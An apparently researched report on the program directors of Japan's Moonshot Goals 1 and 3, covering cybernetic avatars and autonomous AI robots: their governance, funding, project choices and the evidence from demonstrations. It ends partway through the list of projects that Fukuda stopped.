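# Norihiro Hagita and Toshio Fukuda, Program Directors of Japan's Moonshot Goals 1 and 3

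## What a Moonshot program director decides

Norihiro Hagita, who chairs the Art Science Department at Osaka University of Arts, directs Goal 1 of Japan's Moonshot Research and Development Program. Goal 1 concerns "cybernetic avatars," which are robots, on-screen figures or devices in the body that people operate remotely to extend their abilities. Toshio Fukuda, a roboticist and professor emeritus at Nagoya University, directed Goal 3, which concerns AI robots that learn and act by themselves. Both became program directors in 2020. Fukuda left at the end of November 2025, and Yasuo Kuniyoshi succeeded him. Hagita was still director of Goal 1 in late November 2026.

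The Japanese government's Moonshot program funds high-risk research toward long-range national goals, of which there were ten by 2025. Each goal has a program director, who chooses and steers its research projects. How much Hagita and Fukuda shaped Goals 1 and 3 depends on what a director may decide and what others had already decided.

### From the government to the laboratory

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, gave its reasons for the program in *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018). It wanted science to help with an aging and shrinking population, natural disasters and climate change. An earlier program, ImPACT, had given selected managers wide authority over risky five-year research from 2013. CSTI credited ImPACT with some significant results in a short time, but found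 part of the work "neither daring nor original enough" and worried that few foreign researchers took part. The European Union, the United States and China were also spending far more on such research.

The government planned to spend a little over 100 billion yen over five years on the first six goals, as Jiji Press reported in *政府、2050年までにAIロボ開発 「ムーンショット目標」を選定* (2020). The money is in multi-year funds, which makes it easier to regroup projects as results come in.

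The program's operating guidelines, the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の運用・評価指針* (2020), which the ministries last revised in August 2025, limit support for a goal to ten years from the start of its first project. Goals 1 and 3 finished their fifth year at the end of November 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の進捗状況等の評価について* (2025), so the directors' funding runs out around the end of November 2030, about twenty years before the goals' target date of 2050.

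CSTI decides the goals and the targets under them, after advice from the Visionary Council, a panel of outside experts. For Goals 1 and 3, the science ministry, MEXT, then writes a research concept that defines the fields to fund. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) appoints a program director for each goal and recruits project managers in consultation with the director. Each project manager leads one project and its research teams. JST ran seven of the ten goals, according to its *Moonshot R&D Program Overview* (2025).

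### Powers and their limits

A director's influence starts with the call for proposals. In instructions accompanying MEXT's *R&D concept of "Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn..."* (2020), Fukuda asked applicants for an outlook at three, five and ten years and another for 2050. They had to combine forecasting from present technology with backcasting, or planning backwards from a desired future to the steps needed now. Fukuda also gave examples for targets that the government had left loose. One official target for 2030 called for robots that work unattended in "specific circumstances". His examples were robots that farm, log or build on level ground in settled weather, or that work in outer space, but he told applicants they need not keep to them. In *AI and Robots for Moon Shot Program* (2024), he explained that the program as a whole also set its milestones by working back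 from 2050.

The next decision is which projects to choose. The directors and outside experts reviewed applications from 127 applicants, and in September 2020 JST (2020) announced 19 project managers for four goals. The new managers then had to rework their projects under the director, who judged whether the revised plans were sound (JST, *ムーンショット型研究開発事業におけるプロジェクトマネージャーの決定について*, 2020).

The director also drafts the portfolio, which is the set of projects under the goal and the division of money and tasks among them. The Cabinet Office wants directors to fund different methods for reaching the same end, and to weigh risky projects with large potential benefits against safer ones with modest benefits. A promising idea with open technical questions can start as a small feasibility study, and its budget then rises or falls with its progress. Directors should move money toward projects that go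 well and stop those with no prospect of results. These powers were largely the same in the first version of the guidelines, which the Cabinet Office and two ministries issued on 4 February 2020. Later revisions added a duty to plan for the years between the end of funding and 2050.

A goal's portfolio of projects can change substantially when its program director changes. JST linked its selection of 14 new project managers for Goal 3 to the change from Fukuda to his successor.

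Most of these powers are powers to propose. JST makes the final decision on the portfolio and, after consulting the director, decides whether a project continues, changes or ends. JST normally reports once a year to a Strategy Promotion Council of officials, researchers and people from industry, which approves or comments on the mix of projects and the funding policy. Project managers can themselves speed up, slow down or redirect individual pieces of research, under the director's general command.

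The director may not lead a project or work as a researcher in his own program, because he helps choose who gets the money. His term is normally five years. JST can reappoint him, and it can replace him if it finds that he is not doing the job. He cannot change the goal or its targets, but he can argue for a change when CSTI reviews the program.

### The reviews

Reviews take place in the third and fifth years, and in the eighth and tenth if the program continues that long. For Goals 1 and 3, the eighth year runs from December 2027 to November 2028. JST carries out a self-evaluation in most other years. Two different groups give grades in a review year, and the difference between them affects how much weight the grades deserve.

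The director grades the projects with help from his advisers. JST calls this an external evaluation, although the director helped select the projects and has supervised them since. JST's *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）* sets out the procedure for Goal 1 and schedules project reviews for the third, fifth and eighth years. The graders consider progress against rival work in Japan and abroad, the prospects of reaching the project's aims, the manager's leadership and links with industry, among other things. In August 2025 Hagita and 12 others met over two days to grade seven projects, and all seven received favorable marks. Because a director has an interest in the success of projects he helped select, such marks are better evidence of what he values than of how good the work is. As checks on the director, JST publishes the grades with written comments, and a proposal to end a project goes to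 JST's governing committee.

JST convenes panels of outside experts to grade the program as a whole. They judge whether the portfolio suits the goal, how the research is progressing, and how well JST supports the director. They also judge the director's management, including how he supervises the project managers and how ready he is to change course.

In the fifth year, CSTI also decides whether the program continues. The Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 CSTI５年目評価実施要領* (2024) describes the steps. The director and JST first report to CSTI's expert members. The Cabinet Office then collects the members' questions and drafts a verdict. The director and JST answer the questions at a second meeting, and CSTI's full meeting makes the decision. CSTI assesses progress toward the 2030 targets across the whole goal rather than individual projects.

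This procedure gives the director more say than the formal chain suggests. In his report, he must clarify the 2030 targets and add detail where needed to show progress, and he must indicate how the targets or the portfolio should change to address gaps. CSTI therefore judges a program partly against the director's own interpretation of its targets. In November 2025, the Cabinet Office proposed continuing Goals 1 and 3 with revised targets.

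### The goals and targets of 2020

Goal 1 is to create, by 2050, a society in which people are free from limitations of body, brain, space and time. Goal 3 is to create, by the same year, AI robots that learn on their own, adapt to their surroundings, become more intelligent and act alongside people. The table condenses the original targets from the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* and *Moonshot Goal 3*.

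| Subject | Target for 2030 | Target for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: avatar infrastructure | One person operates more than 10 avatars on one task, as fast and as accurately as a single avatar | Many people jointly operate large numbers of avatars and robots on large, complex tasks |
| Goal 1: life with avatars | Anyone who wishes can augment physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities for specific tasks; researchers propose a new way of life that society will welcome | Anyone who wishes can raise those abilities to the top level; the new way of life spreads |
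| Goal 3: robots among people | Robots behave well with people under certain conditions, and over 90% of people feel comfortable with them | Robots match or exceed human physical abilities, are comfortable to be with, and grow along with a person's life |
| Goal 3: robots in science | An automated system helps to find scientific principles and solutions for specific problems | An automated system thinks and acts for itself in natural science, with the aim of making important discoveries |
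| Goal 3: robots in difficult places | Robots work unattended, under human supervision, in specific circumstances | Robots judge and act by themselves where people find it hard to act |

Only two of the five targets for 2030 contain a number: ten avatars per operator, and 90% of people at ease with a robot. The others use phrases such as "specific tasks" and "certain conditions", which left the directors much room to interpret them. The official English texts also differ. In MEXT's version of February 2020, the scientific robot system is meant to discover principles by 2030, while in the Cabinet Office's version it only supports the process of discovery.

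### Who wrote the goals

Neither Hagita nor Fukuda wrote his goal as its director, because JST could appoint directors only once the goals existed. A government strategy council under the chief cabinet secretary settled on the first six goals on 21 January 2020, as Koiwai reported in *ムーンショット型研究開発６目標決定 ヒトと同等の能力持つロボットなど* (2020), and CSTI adopted them two days later. A set of documents from July 2020 for Goal 7, the health goal, names Hagita and Fukuda as the directors of Goals 1 and 3, so JST appointed them between January and July.

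Fukuda, however, had a large part in the wording of Goal 3 before he became its program director. On 24 October 2019 he spoke to CSTI's expert members as the intended chair of a working group on AI and robots. According to the minutes, CSTI's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議有識者議員懇談会 議事概要* (2019), he discussed creating robots that learn and act by themselves through the "co-evolution" of AI and robots, by which he meant that each technology improves the other. Three months later, the Japanese wording of Goal 3 used nearly the same phrase and added that the robots live alongside humans. The English version left out the word "co-evolution".

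The group met on 18 December 2019 at a symposium in Tokyo where researchers discussed candidate goals. *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (Moonshot International Symposium, 2019) sets out the group's conclusions. The goal it proposed differs from the English text of Goal 3 only in minor phrasing, and its three targets for 2050 are almost the same as those CSTI adopted. The list at the end of the document had no targets for 2030. CSTI adopted the 2030 targets with the rest five weeks later, and it is less clear who drafted them.

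Fukuda also had earlier proposals to work from. The Visionary Council had published 25 sample goals, and the group's full report for the Moonshot International Symposium lists four of them as reference points: automated farming, automated construction, an AI system capable of Nobel-level discoveries, and robots in space. Their influence is clear in the targets on science and on difficult places. The group's title included "co-evolution" by October, so Fukuda may not have introduced the term.

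Hagita's part was smaller. He was one of ten named discussants in the group that drafted Goal 1, and spoke in its session on freeing people from the limitations of the brain. The Moonshot International Symposium's *Expanding human potential toward a society in which everyone can pursue their dreams* (2019) lists Miwako Doi as the group's chair and Hiroaki Kitano as her deputy. The group's draft became Goal 1 after CSTI removed the closing words "with harmonious empowerment". The group also supplied the term "cybernetic avatar", which its full report for the symposium uses for both remote stand-ins for a person and technology that strengthens the person's own body and mind. This broad definition later gave Hagita a wide choice of projects.

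CSTI changed the Goal 1 targets more than the Goal 3 targets. It replaced the group's "Cybernetic Avatar Capitalism" with "cybernetic avatar infrastructure". The group had wanted anyone to be able to reach the level of the best experts in selected fields; CSTI wrote "the top level" and added the new way of life. As with Goal 3, the group's closing list had nothing for 2030, so the figure of ten avatars per operator was added later. Hagita could have influenced the draft as a participant, but nothing identifies any of its wording as his. Doi, Kitano and at least three other members of the 2019 group were still involved in August 2025, when they sat with Hagita to grade his projects.

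Credit for any part of the two programs therefore depends on whether CSTI set it, the director chose it, or a project produced it. CSTI set the number of avatars that one person should be able to operate by 2030. Hagita chose which teams would work toward that number and what share of the money each would get, subject to JST's approval. The projects have to show whether an operator can control ten avatars at full speed and accuracy. Credit is harder to assign in Fukuda's case, because much of what CSTI set for Goal 3 came from a group he had chaired.

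## Hagita's case for avatars operated by people

Hagita worked in communications research and robotics before becoming a Program Director. He took a master's degree in electrical engineering at Keio University in 1978 and joined a laboratory of Japan's public telephone corporation, which later became NTT. From 2001 he directed laboratories at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Kyoto, including its robotics laboratory from 2009, according to a profile in a 2022 Cabinet Office document. He moved to Osaka University of Arts in 2019. By 2021 he was also supervising a JST program on collaboration between people and machines.

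At ATR, Hagita had already encountered the central problem of Goal 1, how one person can operate several robots at once. In *Keynote Live*, a talk to a conference of the American standards body NISO, Hagita (2021) described a 2008 experiment in Osaka in which one person operated four robots at the same time, each dealing with different passers-by. The student operators sometimes became confused, so the team built a system to manage their tasks. Other groups have since worked on the same problem, and *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) cites examples from 2012 to 2023.

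### Why one person should operate several avatars

Hagita's argument starts from Japan's shrinking workforce. He told the NISO audience that by 2055 there would be almost as many people over 65 as people aged 15 to 64, which was too strong. In 2022 a parliamentary vice-minister put the over-65 share for 2050 at nearly 38%, according to Cabinet Office minutes, and at that share the two groups would be equal only if children made up about a quarter of the population. The decline is still serious. In his April 2025 report to CSTI, *目標1「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」*, Hagita planned for a workforce 6% smaller by 2030 and 24% smaller by 2050.

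In *Visualizing a reality using cybernetic avatars*, a 2021 JST interview, Hagita said that elderly people and those who care for relatives or children may want to work but cannot move freely. Operating a robot or on-screen figure in a distant shop or school would let them take part.

Recruiting more people has a limit, however, because a person operating one robot still does one person's work. The target of ten avatars per operator is meant to raise output per worker. Hagita told officials in 2022 that it was a technical answer to the fall in the working population. In slides for a March 2021 symposium on the Cabinet Office program, he compared the operator of ten or more robots, who could finish a large, complex task quickly, to a conductor.

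Todd Carpenter, who hosted the NISO talk, passed on a question about whether operators would have to overcome the limits of their brains, and added that he could barely control his one body. Hagita replied that a drummer learns to play many drums at once, and that practice with avatars would extend people's abilities in the same way. He accepted that the limit would differ from person to person.

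Automation is the more practical part of his answer. In the JST interview, he described avatars that switch from remote operation to responding by themselves, for example by not approaching people who look busy. *Cybernetic Avatar* (Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana, 2025), a book from the largest Goal 1 project, describes avatars that rely on automation even more. They run almost autonomously, and the operator takes direct control only when necessary.

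This blurs the border with Goal 3. Hagita distinguished the two goals by intention, telling the NISO audience that an avatar always reflects what its operator wants, while a fully autonomous robot might not. He also wanted the goals to stay separate because taxpayers fund both. But an operator with ten avatars can give each one only a tenth of their attention on average, so software has to control most of what an avatar does from moment to moment. The gain in productivity therefore depends largely on the kind of autonomy that Goal 3 was set up to develop.

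### Three types of avatar

The Cabinet Office program's current page for Goal 1 gives Hagita's definitions of three types of cybernetic avatar, or CA.

A "socio CA" extends what individuals and groups can do in society. In a trial that began in February 2021, elderly people remotely operated an avatar to greet nursery-school children in place of the staff.

A "BMI-CA" takes its commands from a brain-machine interface, a device that reads brain signals. JST reported in March 2026 that a person with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, had entered simple sentences by thought alone through an implanted device. Dialogue software turned these sentences into natural conversation. The user could also grasp and move objects with a robot arm. Until at least April 2025, Hagita counted brain-controlled avatars as socio CAs.

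An "in-body CA" works inside the body to monitor health or treat disease. One example is a swallowable capsule thermometer powered by stomach acid. Another is a pair of modified immune cells, one of which finds marked cancer cells while the other kills them. The pair worked in cell cultures.

The immune cells stretch the idea of an avatar, since they follow signals that researchers designed in advance and nobody steers them as a person steers a robot. The remote control Hagita described in April 2025 was four kinds of switch for stopping the cells. He had told the NISO audience that he expected the definition of a cybernetic avatar to change from year to year, and the definition he inherited from the 2019 drafting group was broad enough to allow that. *Cybernetic avatars* (Hagita, Kanai and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by Hagita and all seven project managers, treats everything from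 in-body monitoring to social interaction as one field of remote operation.

### Choosing the seven projects

Hagita matched the three project managers of 2020 to three groups of users. Hiroshi Ishiguro's project was for people who want to act remotely through a courteous robot. Kouta Minamizawa's was for people who want to share skills and experiences through wearable devices, and Ryota Kanai's was for people who can use neither kind of system, such as paralyzed patients. Hagita was familiar with this field. Kanai worked at ATR, and Ishiguro had presented a robot double of himself there in 2006, while Hagita was one of its laboratory directors.

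The first call for proposals had mentioned avatars inside the body, but Hagita told officials in September 2022 that nobody had applied to work on them. He wanted them for people who cannot easily see a doctor, such as an elderly woman living alone on a remote island. The three projects also shared problems that none could solve alone, including security, law and unreliable networks. Hagita wanted managers for these problems and compared them to Sherpas, who watch the whole route while others climb.

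A supplementary budget paid for a second call, which ran from March to May 2022. It drew 11 applicants, seven for the shared problems and four for in-body avatars, and Hagita selected two from each group. One of those selected, the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo, had been a member of Ishiguro's project. The table gives the research funding that JST reported for the first five years.

| Project manager | Start | Task | Funding (billion yen) |
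|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Ishiguro, Osaka University | 2020 | Courteous avatars, with several per operator | 9.08 |
| Ryota Kanai, ATR | 2020 | Avatars controlled by brain signals | 6.34 |
| Kouta Minamizawa, Keio University | 2020 | Sharing skills through avatars, especially among disabled people | 2.99 |
| Fumihito Arai, University of Tokyo | 2022 | Small devices that map conditions inside the body | 2.15 |
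| Yoko Yamanishi, Kyushu University | 2022 | Modified cells that find and remove diseased cells | 2.99 |
| Fumio Shimpo, Keio University | 2022 | Authentication, law and ethics | 2.30 |
| Takeshi Matsumura, National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | 2022 | Networks that keep remote operation stable | 2.26 |

Ishiguro and Kanai together received 55% of about 28 billion yen. Hagita also held money in reserve and paid it out according to how well projects progressed and worked with one another.

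### Four layers and two measures

Hagita sorted the work into four layers so that there would be no gaps between basic research and everyday use. The application layer contains the services that free people from a particular limit. Below it, the middleware layer contains the common software and network rules that let different avatars work together. The core technology layer covers methods such as semi-autonomous control of several avatars. The bottom layer covers basic research in fields such as cognitive science and biology, as well as ethical, legal, social and economic questions.

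Hagita told officials that standardization, which belongs to the middleware layer, was probably the most important task. The Goal 1 and Goal 3 programs worked on it together. In September 2025 the Object Management Group, an international standards body, adopted their specification for connecting different avatars and AI robots.

He judged the whole portfolio by two measures. One was the number of industries using avatars, out of the 16 that make up Japan's gross domestic product. He aimed for ten by 2030 and all 16 by 2050. The other was the number of users, counting people of working age, people over 65 and users abroad. His April 2025 plan has no figure for users. A think tank estimated for him that avatars could add 5.5 trillion yen of economic value in 2030 if many people adopted them.

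Hagita counted six industries in April 2025, and JST counted nine in March 2026. An industry was counted once a project had run a trial in it, so the count reflects how widely the teams experimented but is a poor guide to how much work avatars do. Neither measure covers how well one person can run several avatars.

### The demonstrations

Ishiguro's project had carried out 94 trials by September 2025, in customer service, medicine, education and other fields. In a shop trial that began in November 2021, four people each ran five avatars and told customers where to find products. Over 75% of customers were satisfied and over 80% said they would use the service again. JST's *令和 4 年度プログラム自己評価（年次評価）について（目標 1）* (2023) acknowledged that curiosity could have inflated the results of the short trials of 2021, and reported that Ishiguro had followed them with trials of six months or more.

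JST later reported much higher ratios. One operator ran ten avatars in a Dubai shopping center, and the most in any trial was 20.

In other trials, up to three operators shared control of one avatar. In November 2022, two disabled workers controlled a robot together in a Tokyo café, and one said that even a bedridden person could be a pastry chef. This arrangement uses more labor per machine, so it doesn't directly ease the worker shortage, but it is valuable because it lets people do work that neither could do alone.

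Ishiguro's team built a software platform for running large numbers of avatars and tested it at a commercial complex in Osaka from 10 to 29 September 2024. JST said the platform could run 1,000 avatars of different kinds. In his April 2025 report, Hagita used a Japanese word for a cumulative total (*nobe*), so the 1,000 may not all have been active at once. In 2025 the platform ran for 12 hours a day over the 184 days of the Osaka Expo, through more than 18,000 performances in Ishiguro's pavilion. This is good evidence that the platform is reliable, but it does not show how many avatars one operator can handle.

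The longest-running demonstration is the café, which opened in Tokyo in June 2021. Disabled people who have difficulty leaving home greet customers, take orders and carry drinks through robots called OriHime. By September 2025, the café had received about 160,000 visitors. By then, 180 people had worked as operators, including at temporary cafés elsewhere in Japan and in Denmark. JST put the number still working at over 100 in one part of its March 2026 report and at over 60 in another. Either figure strongly supports Hagita's claim that avatars can bring excluded people into work.

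*"I am both here and there" Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars* (Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which the café's workers controlled several robots. The idea came from the workers, one of whom had tried running two robots after closing time. Six workers, some using eye movements to control a computer, each had access to four robots: one at the entrance, one assigning tables, one at the customers' table and one delivering drinks. They served 24 customers at six tables during a one-hour shift.

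The workers could now accompany customers from the door to the table, and the researchers concluded that this gave the workers more control over their work. Customers were often delighted and occasionally confused to meet the same person in two robots. The trial improved the service more clearly than it saved labor, because all six workers shared the entrance, table-assigning and delivery robots and so ran only about nine robots between them.

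### Testing the 20-avatar result against the target

The 20-avatar result exceeds the number in the original 2030 target. The target's other condition, the speed and accuracy of a single avatar, is harder to meet because several avatars may need help at once. Suppose each of ten avatars needs the operator a tenth of the time, at random moments. When one needs help, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine does too, so at least one has to wait.

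A suitable test would give the same operators the same work, first with one avatar and then with ten or more, and compare waiting times and errors. JST reports the number of avatars and operators and says the service was effective, but its account of the trials doesn't include this comparison. The 2021 satisfaction figures come from a trial with five avatars per person and have no single-avatar baseline.

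The café study does not fill the gap, because its evidence consists of interviews, customer surveys and video, and no worker had more than four robots. Barbareschi and colleagues also noted that in earlier research, switching between avatars could easily reduce performance, and controlling them at the same time tended to make the difficulties worse. The difficulties shrank when all the avatars performed the same action, but that is rarely possible when each one faces a different customer.

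The published data therefore show that one person can operate 20 avatars, but not that the person does so as quickly and accurately as with one avatar. Hagita's interim milestones may help to explain why this comparison is missing. The milestones for 2023 and 2025 were new kinds of work, wider participation and better technology for reading brain signals, so the projects could meet all of them without making the comparison. His April 2025 lists of what the program had and had not achieved did not mention speed or accuracy either.

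### Certification and impersonation

At the NISO talk, the host asked how to stop hackers from taking over the link between a person's brain and a distant avatar. Hagita answered that existing information security might not suit avatars and that the problem needed basic research. The second call then asked for work against hijacking, impersonation and the copying of people's skills.

In October 2022 JST announced a test with a robot built to look like Taro Kono, then Japan's digital minister. The researchers wanted to know whether people would feel that Kono was addressing them. They also asked whether people should treat the robot's actions as Kono's own, since someone else or an AI could be operating it.

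Ishiguro and colleagues want people to be able to work anonymously, under different faces, and see this as a way to recover from mistakes that would follow a person in ordinary life. They accept that a customer may need to know who is operating an avatar that works as a doctor or a police officer, and they call for a way to authenticate avatars. They also suggest licenses, similar to driving licenses, for avatars with unusual strength or speed.

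The program's main response is Shimpo's project, which is developing ways to confirm who the operator is, identify the avatar and certify the link between the two. It is also working on checks that run throughout a session, to detect an impostor who takes over partway through. By March 2026 the team had collected 11 kinds of identifying data from 1,099 people. JST called this the largest collection of its kind but did not say how often the checks catch impostors or wrongly reject genuine operators.

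The project also proposed a certification scheme, which it had not expected to complete until 2030. The scheme defines which avatars it covers, what an assessment examines and which management standards apply. Members of Shimpo's project led the drafting of its main standard, JIS Q 42001, which came out in August 2025. An accreditation body, ISMS-AC, has begun work, and Hagita expected organizations such as the Japan Quality Assurance Organization to issue the certificates.

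Certified avatars carry a mark that people can scan with a smartphone to check that it is genuine. It has anti-counterfeiting features like those on banknotes and passports. The avatars in Ishiguro's Expo pavilion carried the mark. The scheme should make companies more accountable, but a management standard mainly covers how an organization runs its AI systems. It cannot by itself establish that a particular robot is safe or that the right person is operating it at a given moment.

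Ishiguro's team has worked on misconduct by operators. Its "moral computing" software rewrites an operator's inappropriate words as polite ones while keeping the intended meaning. This protects customers, but they may not be hearing what the operator said.

Matsumura's project deals with lost or delayed connections, which can leave a robot stranded or make it respond late. His team developed network software that changes routes when the connection worsens, and in a test with a two-armed robot operated between central Tokyo and Yokosuka, the software made remote control steadier. In April 2025, Hagita still listed continuous operation in places with poor communications as not yet achieved by the program.

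Hagita's interviewer in 2021 also raised the worry that people who choose not to use avatars might be at a disadvantage. Hagita replied that each person would decide whether and how to use the technology. This leaves the worry largely unanswered, because a shop worker whose colleagues each run five avatars may have little choice.

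## Fukuda's case for robots that learn and act by themselves

Fukuda had been an engineering researcher for more than 40 years when JST made him a program director in 2020. According to a 2022 Cabinet Office career summary, he finished his doctoral studies at the University of Tokyo in 1977 and joined a government mechanical engineering laboratory. He became a professor at Nagoya University in 1989 and at Meijo University in 2013. In 2020 he was also president of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. By 2024 he listed himself as a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo. As program director, he held program workshops at the two main robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, and set up an international advisory board.

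Fukuda explained his thinking most fully in a 2022 JST interview, *AI robots becoming partners that support life*. He recalled an experiment from about 30 years earlier. Other researchers' robots looked for a route around obstacles, but his had limbs and moved the obstacles to make a shorter route. He linked this to Goal 3 by saying that whatever blocks a robot probably blocks people too, so a robot that clears the way helps both. In the Japanese version, he said his main research aim was robots that keep making their surroundings easier to live in.

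### Why a robot should manage without an operator

Like Hagita, Fukuda started from Japan's aging population. In his program slides, he wanted robots in dangerous or understaffed workplaces, on new frontiers and in everyday life. Hagita's approach keeps a person at the controls, which requires a good connection. Fukuda was also thinking of places where the connection fails. In his guidelines for the 2022 call for projects, he named space as an environment where communication is difficult.

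Fukuda gave a different reason for robots in the home. He imagined a robot that notices when a person wants water and brings it without a command. He said such a robot might come to feel like part of the person's own body. Hagita wanted avatars to feel much the same way, but Fukuda's robot has to work out the person's intention for itself.

Fukuda thought existing robots were not intelligent enough for this. A factory robot can follow programmed commands, but a robot in a home or at a disaster site meets situations that its training data did not cover. People cope by associating a new situation with an old one. Fukuda argued that deep learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from many examples, was slow to train and poor with unfamiliar inputs. Adding a new skill also meant relearning from scratch, whereas a physics student builds on earlier lessons from school through university.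 He said Goal 3 would be the first program in the world to achieve such step-by-step learning in robots, but gave no evidence.

The main alternative was to train robots on far more data. By March 2025, Fukuda acknowledged in JST's *令和6年度プログラム自己評価（年次評価）について（目標3）* (2025) that learning from huge amounts of real and simulated data had become the mainstream approach, and that companies were getting close to Goal 3's aims. He still held that a robot living with people needs intelligence rooted in its body and its contact with the physical world. Progress with the large-data approach did not disprove this view, but it weakened his earlier claim that Goal 3 was ahead because its robots learned from little data.

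Fukuda argued for developing AI and robot bodies together because a robot can use its body to get information. In his Japanese slides, he described an AI that gathers real-world information through its own body and learns from it. For example, a robot can lift a box to find out how heavy it is, which a program without a body can't do. He called this "active sensing," and wanted robots to apply what they learned in one place to others.

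Fukuda's case also had a strategic side. Mitsuru Ishizuka, one of his advisers, argued that Japan was behind the United States and China in AI and would find it hard to compete, especially in AI that exists only online. In *Moonshot目標3（AIロボット）のAI* (2021), Ishizuka thought Japan had a better chance if it combined AI with robotics, where it was strong.

### Co-evolution and self-organization

In the Japanese instructions for the 2020 call, Fukuda asked every applicant to address co-evolution and "self-organization." He used the second term to mean that AI and robot technologies change their own knowledge and functions to suit their surroundings. The English translation kept both definitions but left out the terms themselves.

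AIREC, a care robot from Shigeki Sugano's project at Waseda, illustrates co-evolution. Its software uses "deep predictive learning", which predicts the next sensor readings and adjusts the robot's movement when the actual readings differ. This suits tasks such as scrambling eggs, in which the food changes as the robot stirs it. The method depends on what the robot can sense, and the team put better force sensors in the hands of its second prototype. Better hands give the software more to learn from, which in turn helps it make more use of them. In March 2025, however, Fukuda acknowledged that the hardware had advanced ahead of the software and that work on linking it to AI had to speed up.

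Kazuya Yoshida's project at Tohoku University illustrates self-organization. Yoshida's team builds lunar robots from modules that work as soon as they are connected. A robot can swap wheels, legs or hands to suit a job, and can replace a broken part. Control of the whole robot is built up from what each module learns. The team also wanted robots to make spare parts from material found on the Moon. To be fully self-organizing, a robot would have to decide which shape it needs and rebuild itself.

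Fukuda's use of the two terms changed over time. A diagram in JST's *令和5年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標３）* (2023) extends co-evolution to people and the environment, whose interaction with the robot raises its knowledge to a higher level. By March 2025 he was using "co-evolution" for robots that touch, understand and support people, and "self-organization" for robots that do what people cannot do or go where they cannot go. These later meanings describe what robots are used for, whereas the 2020 definitions describe how robots improve. A project could therefore fit the later meaning of co-evolution even if its AI and hardware did not improve each other.

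### Choosing the eleven projects

Fukuda began with four large projects in 2020, which he arranged on a chart with two axes. One axis ran from robot research to AI research, and the other from robots that people wear to robots that work alone at a distance. The projects were meant to cover the whole chart.

A year later, Fukuda wanted robots that could also cope with a vacuum and poor communications, since the work on difficult environments was aimed mainly at natural disasters. In the 2022 call he asked for robots to build a base on the Moon, and he hoped this work would contribute to NASA's Artemis program. The robots had to be small because transport to the Moon is expensive, and they had to repair themselves because people could not easily repair them there. He imagined a lunar city in 2050.

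The other gap was a lack of robots that make people smarter. The existing projects used AI to make the robots themselves smarter. Fukuda asked for "awareness AI," which would suggest hypotheses that a scientist's habits of thought might exclude, or motivate people to change their behavior. His examples included nudges that remove anxiety about a new goal. He did not say who should decide which changes are good for a person. One of the projects he chose, led by Mihoko Otake, proposed to start from each user's own values.

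In July 2022 Fukuda chose seven of 20 applicants with help from 15 outside experts (JST, 2022). He didn't know whether their projects' aims were achievable, so he started the projects as small studies for about a year. The table groups all eleven projects by aim and gives the research funding reported in JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*. In the final grades, S means better than planned, A broadly as planned and B partly insufficient.

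| Aim | Project manager | Task | Chosen | Funding (billion yen) | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Shigeki Sugano, Waseda University | One robot for housework and care throughout a person's life | 2020 | 4.17 | S |
| Companionship | Yasuhisa Hirata, Tohoku University | Robots that change shape and stiffness to support each user | 2020 | 4.46 | S |
| Companionship | Shingo Shimoda, Nagoya University | AI that helps people notice and change how they move | 2022 | 0.99 | S |
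| Companionship | Mihoko Otake, RIKEN research institute | Robots that encourage action through conversation | 2022 | 0.37 | Ended early |
| Science | Kanako Harada, University of Tokyo | Robots that plan and carry out experiments with scientists | 2020 | 2.71 | A |
| Science | Yoshitaka Ushiku, Omron Sinic X | AI that reads papers and forms hypotheses | 2022 | 1.78 | B |
| Hard environments | Keiji Nagatani, University of Tsukuba | Teams of construction robots for disaster sites | 2020 | 2.79 | B |
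| Hard environments | Yasuharu Kunii, Chuo University | Swarms of small robots to explore lunar caves | 2022 | 5.36 | S |
| Hard environments | Kazuya Yoshida, Tohoku University | Modular robots to build a lunar base | 2022 | 2.18 | S |
| Hard environments | Munetaka Ueno, space agency JAXA | Inflatable living quarters on the Moon | 2022 | 0.96 | Ended early |
| Hard environments | Keisuke Morishima, Osaka University | Rules of insect behavior for controlling robot groups | 2022 | 0.54 | Ended early |

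Fukuda chose Morishima's project to strengthen AI, but the project's milestones concerned robots on difficult ground. The eleven projects received a total of about 26.3 billion yen. The three lunar projects received almost a third of that, although the original target for hard environments did not mention the Moon. The two science projects received 17%.

The 5.36 billion yen listed for Kunii's project could be a misprint. It is the largest sum in the program, for a project that ran for only three years, and JST does not explain it. In the same 2022 round, JST's guide for new projects under Goals 1 and 6 was at most two to three billion yen each. But the project's work could also plausibly explain a high cost. Kunii's team designed and built a prototype to space specifications and tested ways to drop robots into a cave. JST's *Exploration mission and systems for Lunar Lava Tubes* (2025) adds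 that the team was planning a real mission, including the rocket and lander. drone.jp reported that the Japanese company ispace had agreed to carry the robots to the Moon on several missions from 2028.

### What Fukuda cut

The first four projects had their mid-term review in July 2023. Fukuda and his advisers gave Hirata an S and Sugano an A, and decided to speed up both projects. They gave Harada a B and told her to explain how the parts of her robot scientist would fit together.

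Nagatani also received a B. He had been working on both disaster and lunar robots, and the reviewers saw no sign that either helped the other. He dropped the lunar work and concentrated on rivers blocked by landslides. His team also failed to develop the three-ton construction machine it had planned, because it cost too much.

Outside experts reviewed the whole program that September and found it on course. They approved of the seven additions but thought some research topics were unnecessary for the goal or did not fit the portfolio.

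In November 2023 Fukuda reviewed the seven newer projects and ended three of them. He gave his reasons in slides of March 2024:

- Otake's project was going to miss some of its milestones for 2023, and Fukuda saw no clear path to an AI that could outperform skilled human supporters. Its conversation software went to Sugano's project.
- Morishima's team had steered groups of insects that carried tiny circuit boards, but had not shown how to apply the results to robots. Kunii's project took over the useful tools.
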